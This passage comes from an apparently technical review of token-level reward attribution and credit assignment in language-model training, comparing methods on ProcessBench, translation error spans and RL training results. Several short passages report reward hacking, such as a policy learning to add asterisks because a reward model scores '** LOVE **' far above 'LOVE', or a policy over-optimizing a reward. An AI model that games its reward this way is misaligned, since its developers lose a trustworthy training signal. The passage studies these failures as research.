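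Hu and colleagues come closest to testing a prediction. For each of 100 batches, they trained two copies of a model for a single step, one with DATC and the other with GRPO. They then compared two estimates of DATC's advantage over GRPO, one that treated each position as independent and one based on the actual change in the model's parameters. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.62. However, both rely on the same kind of linear approximation to the reward, so their agreement can't show that the approximation is accurate. A stronger test would be to generate new responses after the update and score them.

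They also show four excerpts with token weights. In one, a response corrects "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", and the word "accurately" gets a very high weight. That weight looks sensible, but four selected excerpts can show at most that the weights are plausible.

The proofs that ABC and SCAR leave the best policy unchanged also don't show that these methods identify which tokens moved the reward, because any division of the same total across the tokens, even a random one, leaves it unchanged.

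A planted marker would be a better test of all four methods. For DATC, the tester would have to control how likely the policy was to write the marker, because the credit depends on that too.

### Scoring every one-token response

A one-token response mostly avoids the division problem, because no other token in the response can share the credit. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of the ten ranked in the top twenty on a public leaderboard.

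The models' average scores over the tokens they shared ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another. ABC would give most one-word answers negative credit with the first model and positive credit with the second. This difference reflects the arbitrary zero point more than any disagreement about values.

The rankings differed too, even between two models from one developer. The Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" 4.6 and the obscure word "sonder" 4.2, and it scored slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores to "homosexuals" and ".assertFalse", a piece of computer code. Most tokens in a vocabulary are fragments that nobody would give as an answer, so some of the differences come from text far outside the training data.

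A second comparison used more sensible answers. Christian and colleagues took more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked by comparing them in pairs, and asked the models which was the greatest. On average, two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way (Kendall's τ of 0.55), and a model and the visitors about 65% (τ of 0.29). The visitors weren't a representative sample, so their ranking is only a rough standard.

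A token's score also depended on the question, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of the word. When the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the best, negative words generally scored higher, as they should. But some tokens, including "sonder" and noncommittal answers such as "depends", scored well on both prompts, and many scored badly on both.

Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to score higher. The table shows in how many of the ten models this effect was statistically significant, before and after controlling for how positive or negative each word was.

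| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Most of the effect for the best thing seems to have come from positive words being common, but the effect for the worst thing remained after the adjustment. The likely source is the language model each reward model started from, though the study doesn't establish this.

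### Faithful scores from a flawed model

Some of these scores are clearly flawed. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th among roughly 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness caused this, because names of identity groups may appear mostly in rejected responses. They couldn't trace the cause, partly because developers document their training data poorly.

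If such a model scores a harmless sentence that mentions one of these groups, a faithful attribution may give the group's name a large negative score. That score is useful to an auditor because it exposes the bias, but it doesn't mean that the name made the sentence worse. ABC could hide the same bias, since it would give the name positive credit whenever the sentence as a whole had a positive reward.

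High scores call for the same caution. Christian and colleagues also used an optimization method to search for short responses that the smallest model scored highly. "LOVE" scored 4.6, and "** LOVE **" scored 9.0. Deleting the asterisks therefore lowers the score by 4.4 points, nearly half the total. This attribution accurately shows what moved the reward, and a policy trained on it would learn to add asterisks.

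## Do the scores agree with errors that people marked?

A faithful attribution can expose a reward model's bias without helping a reader find mistakes. To help with that, the scores must agree with the error spans that people marked. The main evidence comes from machine translation and mathematics, where experts have marked errors in thousands of texts. In both fields, the better outcome-trained scores beat chance but miss many of the marked errors.

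### Marked words in translations

Professional translators often evaluate a machine translation by marking each error and grading its severity, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. Automatic metrics such as COMET instead learn from people's ratings of whole sentences and give each translated sentence a single score. Such a metric is effectively an outcome-trained reward model, though it usually also takes as input a correct human translation, called the reference.

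In 2023, Rei and colleagues tested whether token-level scores from COMET and a similar metric, UniTE, pick out the words that experts marked. The texts were news and TED talks, translated from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. They tried four kinds of score:

- the size of the gradient at each word
- attention weights, combined over the five best attention heads
- the same attention weights multiplied by the size of a gradient
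- embedding alignment, which is the highest similarity between a translated word's internal vector and that of any word in the source or reference.

The table gives the best method for each metric, averaged over the three language pairs.

| Metric and extra input | Best method | AUC | Recall@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTE, source only | Attention × gradient | 0.660 | 0.294 |
| UniTE, reference only | Attention × gradient | 0.684 | 0.351 |
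| UniTE, source and reference | Attention × gradient | 0.693 | 0.351 |
| COMET, source and reference | Embedding alignment | 0.679 | 0.352 |

At best, a marked word outranks an unmarked one 69% of the time, and about a third of the top-ranked words are marked errors. Gradient size alone reached an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.61. The lowest results in the table are from the source-only version of UniTE, which is the closest to an ordinary reward model because neither has a correct answer to compare with.

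Rei and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that the metrics use information about individual errors to produce their sentence scores. Embedding alignment, the best method for COMET, doesn't use COMET's score. It checks whether each word resembles something in the reference, which a multilingual language model might do without any training on translation quality. Leiter and colleagues point out that several shared tasks on explaining translation metrics have the same limitation, because they evaluate only whether the explanations are plausible.

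### A blind spot for numbers

Most of the marked errors were minor. On the 2,610 translations in which Rei and colleagues had planted severe errors, Recall@K rose by up to nearly 30% for some types of error. Invented additions were the easiest to find. COMET did worse than the versions of UniTE that use the reference translation, especially on wrong numbers and names and reversed negations.

The difference may come from how the metrics process their input. UniTE processes the translation and the reference together, so attention can link "15" in one to "50" in the other. COMET processes them separately and compares the results afterwards. Rei and colleagues suggest that under separate processing, different numbers end up with very similar internal vectors, which would make a wrong number look like a good match.

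Poor agreement with the planted errors could therefore come from either the scoring method or COMET itself. Other researchers had already found that COMET penalizes wrong numbers and names too little. If a wrong number barely changes COMET's output, a faithful score for that number should be small, even though a translator would call the error serious.

### Training on the marked spans

A more direct solution is to train on span labels. In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) first trained a metric on about a million ratings of whole sentences. They then trained it on 176,000 translations with marked errors, some of them artificial, to label each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error.

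This largely fixed the blind spot. When Guerreiro and colleagues planted wrong numbers in translations, the metric failed to detect any error in at most 3.2% of the translations. Across all types of planted error, this failure rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the type of error, the language pair and the model size.

Natural errors remained difficult to locate. The larger of the two models had a character-level F1 of only 0.28 against the spans that experts marked. GPT-4, given five worked examples and no special training, scored 0.26.

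At least one general language model has since outperformed xCOMET. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professionals mark errors in 225 machine-translated test questions in nine languages. They counted two spans as matching if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one. On this measure, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.55 and the larger xCOMET model 0.28, while three other general models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages, but each language had only 25 questions and one annotator.

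Some of the disagreement was about where an error begins and ends, and some was about what counts as an error. One English question said "terrestrial plants" where it should have said "planets", and the German version translated "plants" correctly. A marker who compares the translation with the original would find no error there, but a marker who checks whether the German makes sense would find one.

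Neither xCOMET nor GPT-5.2 is an outcome-trained reward model. Their results show that low agreement on natural errors also occurs without outcome training, and that better agreement is possible.

### The first wrong step in a math solution

ProcessBench tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a math solution. Zheng and colleagues built it from 3,400 solutions by 12 language models, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition mathematics (MATH) to Olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). In one solution, the model correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208°, and the experts marked the later step where it writes that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign.

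Nikulkov used ProcessBench in 2026 to compare outcome-trained models with models trained on step labels. The outcome-trained models in the table all start from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows F1 scores in percent. The last column is the average without GSM8K, calculated from the other columns.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
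| *Outcome labels* | | | | | | |
| Coherent model, math data | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 | 36.9 |
| Implicit reward (DPO) | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| Implicit reward without reference policy | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 | 37.8 |
| Attention redistribution | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Coherent model, general preferences | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
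| *Step labels* | | | | | | |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen math model (7B), human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 75.3 |

(Nikulkov reports an average of 23.7 for the coherent model trained on general preferences, although its four scores average 23.5.)

Among the outcome-trained models, the coherent one has the highest average, but its 1.7-point lead over DPO's implicit rewards could easily be sampling error. GSM8K also has too much influence on the averages, because Nikulkov tuned the outcome-trained models' verdict rules and thresholds on it. On the other three datasets, the implicit reward without a reference policy does slightly better than the coherent model.

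That result matters because, without a reference policy, a token's score is β times its log-probability under the trained model. This score is the surprisal baseline with the sign reversed, except that outcome training has changed the probabilities. The comparison doesn't include the same model's surprisal before training, so we can't tell how much the outcome labels contributed.

A related experiment suggests that the starting model may contribute a lot. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, had Qwen2.5 14B put a plus or minus after each step and used the probabilities of the two marks to locate the first error. With no further training, this gave an average F1 of 37.2. Training the model to agree with its own judgments over batches of solutions, without labels for steps or final answers, raised the average to 48.4. This shows that a language model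 can find many errors without outcome labels, but not that those labels are useless, since Qwen2.5 14B is a larger and different model from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Scores no better than a good guess

An F1 in the low 20s is very weak evidence of error detection, because someone could get that score by guessing without reading the solutions. Suppose the first error falls at the same step, say the second, in a quarter of faulty solutions. A guesser who answers "no error" a third of the time and names that step otherwise would be right on 33% of error-free solutions and 17% of faulty ones, for an F1 of 22%. The true share for the most common position may differ, but many first errors do fall within the first few steps.

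Nikulkov applied attention redistribution to the coherent model trained on math, and the method scored 24.7, compared with 44.9 for the model's own prefix scores. The method probably does worse because it gives every token's credit the same sign as the whole reward, so it can't separate steps that helped from steps that hurt.

The coherent model trained on general preferences did no better, although it correctly ranked 84.7% of response pairs using only the first half of each response. Predicting which response people will prefer is evidently a different skill from finding a mathematical error. Training the same kind of model on solutions labeled by their final answers raised its average to 44.9, so the subject of the training data made a large difference.

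### Where the step labels came from

Step labels account for only part of the gap between 44.9 and 78.3, because the best step-labeled model also has nine times as many parameters and starts from a model specialized in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, is a closer match in size and scores 56.5. But it also starts from a math model, so the labels may not explain all of the remaining gap either.

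The source of the labels matters too. The weakest step-labeled models were two from RLHFlow, which averaged 26.6 and 28.4. Their training labels roughly follow Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by how often continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. Those labels estimate value, so the low scores partly show how poorly value labels predict human ones.

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for this. The labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations, so they may not fit steps from other models. And a solution can contain an error and still reach the correct answer.

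Other training methods haven't matched the most heavily supervised models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its new method beat an ordinary step-supervised model trained in the same setup. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step supervision, had the best overall result, and a model trained on automatically inferred step labels had a very low F1.

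### An outcome-trained model that agreed with people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) report the most encouraging result for outcome training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. On a validation set of 913 steps, its predictions agreed with human labels 85% of the time but with outcome labels, the kind used in training, only 77% of the time.

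Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize correct steps than to work out the final answer for itself. But a model that simply tracks value would show the same pattern. Suppose a six-step solution fails because of a slip in step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Human label | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
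| Ideal value | high | high | high | low | low | low |

The ideal value matches all six human labels but only three of the outcome labels, because the outcome label marks the correct steps before the error as wrong. We should therefore expect a good forecast of success to agree more with people than with the labels it was trained on.

The human labels were also unusually close to value. Annotators looked for the first step that either stated something false or made the correct solution unreachable unless the writer undid it. All later steps counted as wrong, so a slightly late prediction reduced agreement only a little. If the model's prediction had dropped at step 5 instead of step 4, it would still have matched five of the six labels, but the answer would count as a failure on ProcessBench.

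Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from these problems, where bad reasoning rarely produces a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues later measured how quickly that changes with difficulty. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was:

| Dataset | Correct answer but a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
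| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

On Omni-MATH, a correct final answer therefore says little about whether every step is sound.

### When people and value should disagree

Low agreement with human labels isn't always a failure, because a score can track the expected outcome perfectly and still differ from the labels. Yuan and colleagues note that researchers have defined a step's reward as its correctness, as the expected outcome after it, and as the change in expected outcome it causes. The last two definitions don't measure whether the step itself is correct.

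An error doesn't always hurt the outcome. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a solution that states there are "2 days in a day", then multiplies by two as the problem requires and gets the right answer. A person should mark that sentence as an error, but a value estimate shouldn't fall much. Most errors in the translated test questions probably didn't change whether a model answered correctly either, since Thellmann and colleagues estimate that a translation error lowered language models' accuracy on a question by about 6 to 8 percentage points. The earlier arithmetic examples also showed that a writer can correct a slip, and that a correct step can lead to a dead end.

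Omissions raise a different problem, because missing text has no token to score. If a translation leaves out "not", every remaining word may still be accurate. A token-level method has to assign the error to a word that is present, while a human marker may choose a different word or mark the untranslated word in the source. ProcessBench avoids some of this difficulty by labeling whole steps, and it counts leaving out a necessary condition or justification as an error.

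People may also mark faults that have nothing to do with the final answer. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o take correct math solutions and add flaws such as redundant steps, contradictions and missing conditions. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, while the best open process reward model in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2. On redundant steps, people scored 80.2 and the model scored 50.4. An unnecessary step usually doesn't prevent a correct answer, so a score that tracks the chance of success would miss it too.

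After the first error, it is unclear even how a person should label a step. Zheng and colleagues imagine a solution that calculates x = 2 instead of 3 and then applies valid algebra to that result. The later steps follow logically but are part of a wrong solution. ProcessBench ignores these steps, Uesato and colleagues count them all as wrong, and PRMBench labels every step.

The type of error label also determines whether to test the value or its change from one step to the next. After an error that ruins the solution, the value stays low, which fits labels that count every later step as wrong. The change in value is large at the error and near zero afterwards, which fits labels that mark only the first error. Swapping these pairings could make a good value estimate look bad.

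### Finding the step is easier than finding the token

ProcessBench solutions have between five and nine steps on average, and a model can identify the faulty step without identifying the faulty token. Nikulkov's rules compare the scores at the ends of consecutive steps. Implicit rewards and attention redistribution give each token a number, and the score at the end of a step is the running total of those numbers. A penalty on the line break that ends a faulty step therefore counts as much as a penalty on the wrong number inside it.

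A step's total reward can be useful even when the way it is divided among tokens is not. This explains how implicit rewards can average 43.2 on ProcessBench even though Chen and colleagues found a solution where the largest rewards fell on line breaks. Zheng and colleagues had a language model reorganize the ProcessBench solutions so that each step was a logically complete unit, which makes the step totals easier to interpret than totals over arbitrary stretches of text.

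Nikulkov gives some token-level examples, including the Fibonacci responses described earlier. In another, a solution contains "2y = 2, so y = 2", and the coherent model's score drops at the tokens that introduce the error. The examples are all short and simple, so they can't show how often the score would drop at the right token in longer solutions.

The translation results do test individual words, but COMET and UniTE can use the whole sentence when processing each word, and they did best when they compared the sentence with a correct translation. An ordinary reward model reads a chat response left to right and has no correct response to compare it with, so its token-level scores may agree less well with human marks.

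Nikulkov cites a 2023 project in which Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had people label irrelevant or incorrect passages in language-model responses and used the labels to train reward models. Researchers could use similar labels to test an outcome-trained reward model, provided they didn't also use them to train the model or choose the threshold. They could check separately whether the model finds the faulty sentence and whether its lowest scores within that sentence fall on the marked words.

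## Does better training prove that the scores are right?

Token-by-token error labels are expensive, so the usual evidence for token-level scores is that a language model trained on them beats one trained on a single reward per response. The gains are often large. But wrong scores can also improve training, and accurate ones can make it worse, so the gains don't establish that the scores are faithful, track value or agree with human marks.

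### The case for the scores

P2T, the gradient method of Wu and colleagues, divides a process reward model's step scores among tokens. Adding it to GRPO raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 9.4 points in five text-only settings, and it helped in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, P2T reached GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third of the steps.

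The table gives results for P2T and three other methods. PRIME trains an implicit reward model on final-answer labels while the policy learns. RED uses the differences between prefix scores as rewards, and DATC reweights tokens using the reward model's gradients.

| Method | Measure | Ordinary training | With token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Average accuracy, math and code | 33.5 | 36.0 |
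| P2T | Average accuracy, math and code | 33.5 | 40.7 |
| RED | Wins against the starting model, judged by GPT-4 | 33.5 | 59.5 |
| DATC | AlpacaEval win rate | 37.4 | 49.6 |

The PRIME figures come from Wu and colleagues' comparison. The RED and DATC rows show some of those methods' largest gains. Cao and colleagues report that models trained with SCAR, the Shapley method, learned faster and reached higher final rewards than models trained with ordinary RLHF or attention-based credit, in tests on sentiment control, summarization and instruction following.

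DATC had a higher average than GRPO on all four measures in each of its four settings. This consistency is the best argument that the scores are right, because if they often pointed to the wrong tokens, we would expect worse results somewhere.

Li and colleagues, who developed RED, also treat poor training results as evidence that scores are wrong. In one experiment, training with attention-based credit ended with a lower reward than ordinary PPO (−0.43 against 1.46). They suggest that attention weights may not capture the reward model's true credits.

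The same reasoning would count against RED. When Hu and colleagues trained one model with each method under identical policy-optimization settings, RED's AlpacaEval win rate was 13.2%, far below GRPO's 37.4%. P2T, now working from a model that scores whole responses, reached 36.4% and no longer had a clear advantage. RED helped in one setup and hurt in another, so training results alone can't show whether its scores are right, because they also depend on the reward model, the training algorithm and the task.

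### How wrong scores can help

One reason is mathematical. Suppose a training algorithm uses c(s, a) as the credit for writing token a in state s. The average update in that state is

Σₐ π(a | s) c(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)

Adding the same number b(s) to the credit of every possible token changes this by

b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. A developer could add 100 to every candidate's credit at one position and subtract 100 at the next, and the average update would stay the same. (The extra noise would slow real training.) But the scores would be useless to a reader looking for the worst token in a response. Zhang makes this point in *Credit Without Ground Truth*: useful learning doesn't require a correct ordering of the steps.

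Potential-based shaping allows similar freedom in choosing the scores, because even a random potential leaves the best policy unchanged. So if shaping improves results, that shows only that a finite training run went better.

Some gains are also smaller than they look. RED's rewards come from the same reward model that later grades the trained policy, so the policy could get a higher grade by exploiting that model better. GPT-4 provides a separate check. The table shows results on a question-answering dataset. Net wins are the percentage of wins against the starting model minus the percentage of losses.

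| Starting model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | Net wins, PPO | Net wins, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

RED raised the reward in all three cases, but GPT-4 clearly preferred its responses only for the oldest model. For the other two, RED had both more wins and more losses.

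Larger updates can also produce gains. Dense rewards may make updates larger, and so does a higher learning rate. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubled the learning rate for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and gained 1.9 points without any token scores. On another model, the same change lowered performance by about 3 points. If the baseline is untuned, an improvement attributed to the scores may therefore be one that a different learning rate would also have produced.

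Uneven credit might also act as regularization by adding noise that keeps the policy from overfitting to a few responses. Or the scores might mainly identify tokens the policy is uncertain about. Updates to near-certain tokens change little, so shifting weight toward uncertain ones could help even if the scores don't indicate which of those tokens were good.

### Equal credit and shuffled credit

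Training on two baselines from the earlier tests, equal credit and shuffled credit, can separate some of these explanations. Comparing the original credit with equal credit that has the same total shows whether uneven credit helps at all. If shuffled credit works as well as the original, the gain didn't depend on which tokens received more credit.

Wu and colleagues compared P2T, which divides a step's reward among its tokens by attribution, with a control that gives every token its step's reward. On seven math benchmarks, GRPO averaged 48.0%, the control averaged 50.6%, and P2T averaged 53.8%. A larger total reward is unlikely to explain P2T's 3.2-point lead over the control, since P2T's bonuses increase the total reward of a 20-token step by only 2.5%.

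The ablations don't include shuffled credit, but one of them is a partial substitute. With the end-of-response marker as the blank token, accuracy is 50.3%, no better than with equal credit. Concentrating reward on some tokens apparently isn't enough to improve accuracy, and the choice of tokens matters.

GRPO is the equal-credit control for DATC, because DATC's weights average 1 within each response. Hu and colleagues also trained a model with shuffled weights. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 32.6%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO and 49.6% for DATC. The spread across DATC's three seeds was only 1.1 points, so this is good evidence that the positions of the weights mattered. DATC's gain over equal credit was 12 points. The 17-point gap between DATC and the shuffled version overstates the benefit, because the misplaced weights did some harm.

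The shuffling test doesn't rule out that the gain comes from weighting tokens by uncertainty, because shuffling also breaks the link between a token's weight and the policy's confidence. Hu and colleagues tested a variant that used the sizes of the two gradients but ignored whether they pointed the same way, and its win rate was only 1.5%. But in responses with negative advantages, this variant gives the most weight to the tokens with the smallest gradients, so it isn't a plain uncertainty weighting. A cleaner test would shuffle weights only among tokens to which the policy had given similar probabilities.

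*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed set of controls. Its method, FACTOR, trains agents in simulated worlds, where an action is a short command of several tokens. A value head sets how much credit each action gets. FACTOR then divides that credit among the action's tokens by comparing the model's probabilities for them when its input does and doesn't include what happened next. Neither score comes from a reward model, but the controls would work for one. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

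| Credit | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) | ScienceWorld (experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |
| Equal across actions | 89.9 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| Shuffled across actions | 90.8 | 82.5 | 44.9 |
| Equal across an action's tokens | 92.2 | 80.8 | 46.8 |
| Shuffled across tokens | 90.3 | 80.7 | 45.6 |

The standard deviations range from 0.4 to 1.3 points. In ScienceWorld, shuffling the actions' credits lowered the score by 4.0 points and removed nearly all of FACTOR's advantage over its main baseline, which scored 44.7. In WebShop, shuffled credits worked just as well as the original ones, but a developer who tested only there and saw FACTOR beat its baseline by 2.4 points might have concluded that the original credits were right. The division of credit among tokens made no difference in ALFWorld but helped in the other two environments.

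Ma and colleagues also tested the token credits without retraining. In ALFWorld, they replaced some of an action's tokens with random words of the same part of speech and similar frequency, then let the agent continue. For actions with positive credit, replacing the quarter of tokens with the highest credit lowered the average return 13.7 points more than replacing the quarter with the lowest. The gap was 4.8 points when they chose tokens by surprisal, and 10.2 points when they compared high-credit and low-credit tokens of similar surprisal. This is more direct evidence that the credits track value than a training curve is, because the test measures how changing the tokens affects the outcome. However, verbs and object names tend to have high credit, and replacing them tends to have a large effect, so the scores may partly reflect the type of word.

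### Accurate scores that train badly

The inference from training results also fails in the other direction. Singh and colleagues did 1,668 training runs on six small models, many to test rewards based on rollouts. They cut each math solution at five points, sampled continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the estimated chance of success. Sampling more continuations makes these estimates more accurate.

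On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with rewards from four continuations per cut scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With equal token budgets, the rollout method completed only 50 updates to GRPO's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. A second study with twelve new seeds varied the number of continuations. The table shows the difference from GRPO in percentage points.

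| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The trained model did worse as the rewards became more accurate, because more accurate rewards required more tokens. Anyone who judged the scores by the final model's performance would therefore rank the less accurate scores above the more accurate ones.

The rollout reward can also make training worse. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, Singh and colleagues added it to GRPO's usual signal. With a low weight, the result was equivalent to ordinary GRPO within 3 points. With a high weight, the model finished 12.4 points behind, and its accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training. Yet the relevant part of the reward's update still pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to an independent estimate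 of the direction that improves accuracy. Singh and colleagues think the model over-optimized the reward, since its outputs became much more random and drifted far from the original model's.

They applied the same direction test to an implicit reward in the style of PRIME, which compares the policy with a reference model. Its average similarity was −0.01, the same as for a shuffled rollout reward. They didn't train on the implicit reward, and PRIME itself trains a separate model to calculate it. The result therefore doesn't refute PRIME's gains, but it does show why they need an explanation beyond the token scores being right.

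The comparison covers models of up to 4 billion parameters and fairly short solutions. VinePPO, which also uses rollouts, trained faster than PPO under a different training recipe. The objection about compute is much weaker for DATC and P2T, which use the reward model's gradients and don't need continuations.

### Log ratios from a better-informed copy

In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether their token scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones before training on those scores. The scores come from a language model rather than a reward model. The language model recomputes the probability of each token in a response with extra information in its prompt, such as an explanation of the solution. Each token's score is a log ratio, like an implicit reward, and measures how the extra information changes that token's probability.

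In their main experiment, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one for each response. The score was

log q(yₜ | sₜ, helpful explanation) − log q(yₜ | sₜ, wrong explanation)

where q is the probability under the model that rereads the response. Bayes' rule explains the appeal of this form. If the two distributions were the policy's own next-token probabilities among continuations that succeed and continuations that fail, the log ratio would equal the change in the log-odds of success that the token causes, which is the identity behind TPPO. The log-odds before the token are the same for every candidate, so the log ratio would rank the candidates by their chance of success.

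Scoring candidates by log-odds wouldn't preserve the size of the differences in their chances of success. Suppose three candidates lead to success 50%, 90% and 99% of the time. Their log-odds are 0, 2.20 and 4.60, so the step from 90% to 99% raises the score more than the step from 50% to 90%, although it adds only 9 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 40.

The larger problem is that a prompt containing a helpful explanation may not make a model write the way it does in its successful attempts. The helpful explanation also hid some of the numbers and often included formatting advice, while the wrong one stated its numbers outright, so the score could reflect wording and format as well as the mathematics.

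Nguyen and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, and tested it on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The average token score separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUC of 0.505, which is about chance. All five ways of adding the scores to training gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for outcome-only GRPO. A separate judge with the same inputs chose the better solution about 94% of the time, so the explanations did contain useful information that the log ratios did not capture.

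In a related analysis, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy received 57–71% of the total absolute credit. Concentrating credit on uncertain tokens therefore isn't enough to make training work.

The results were much better for Qwen3-8B on biology questions, with the correct answer as the extra information:

| Mode | AUC, raw scores | AUC, centered scores | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
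|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 0.924 | 0.751 | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| With extended reasoning | 0.813 | 0.626 | 26.3% | 54.3% |

Centering subtracts the average score of the tokens the policy might have written at that point. For this kind of score, the average is minus the KL divergence between the model's predictions without and with the answer, so it doesn't depend on which token the policy chose. The drop in AUC suggests that much of the raw separation came from how strongly the answer changed the model's predictions, not from the choice of tokens.

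Nguyen and colleagues propose response-level AUC as a practical check before training. The two experiments fit that proposal, but they also differ in model, subject, extra information and training method. The biology results compare the trained model with its starting point, not with outcome-only training, so they show that training helped but not that token scores helped more than a final reward would have.

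### Must good scores separate good responses from bad ones?

Nguyen and colleagues go further and call this separation a necessary condition. They argue that if the average token score can't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones, the individual scores can't be ranking the possible tokens correctly.

Their own first proposition allows exceptions. It says that a score gives the right relative value to every small change in next-token probabilities exactly when

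d(s, a) = ω₀(s) + ω₁(s) Q(s, a), with ω₁(s) > 0

The offset ω₀(s) can differ from state to state. It affects a response's total score but not comparisons between candidate tokens at the same point.

In the earlier two-token example, the policy chooses A or B with equal probability, and it succeeds 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. Suppose the scores are the exact action values plus an offset of −2 after A and +2 after B.

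| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| A, failure | 0.8 | −2 | −1.2 |
| B, success | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| B, failure | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |

A scores above B, and success scores above failure after either one, so the scores rank the options correctly at every choice. But most successes go through A and most failures go through B, which makes the AUC 0.36, worse than chance. Raw scores of this kind can therefore rank every choice correctly without separating successes from failures.

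Their AIME result is stronger evidence, because that test used centered scores, which remove the offsets. If ω₁ is also the same in every state, the centered scores add up to ω₁ times the difference between the final reward and the initial chance of success. This total is positive for every correct response and negative for every incorrect one, so the AUC is 1. True Bayes log ratios would also separate the responses perfectly, because they add up to the change in log-odds from the prompt to the known outcome.

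There are still exceptions if the scale varies between states. In the two-token example, if we multiply the centered scores for the first token by 10, a failure through A totals +2.2 and a success through B totals −2.2, but the AUC is still 0.96. Nguyen and colleagues also capped the size of each score, which could distort the totals. An AUC of 0.505 is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the AIME scores didn't track value well.

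A high AUC is weaker evidence than better training that token-level scores are right. Putting the whole reward on the last token separates correct and incorrect responses perfectly but gives no information about the earlier tokens.

### Replaying the actions

Zhang's audit in ALFWorld, the household game, tests without any training whether step scores improve the choice of where to change course after a failure. For each of 30 failed games, Zhang used a score to choose one of four points at which to intervene. Zhang then replayed the game from that point with several alternative actions, picked the action that succeeded most often, and tested it on a separate set of replays.

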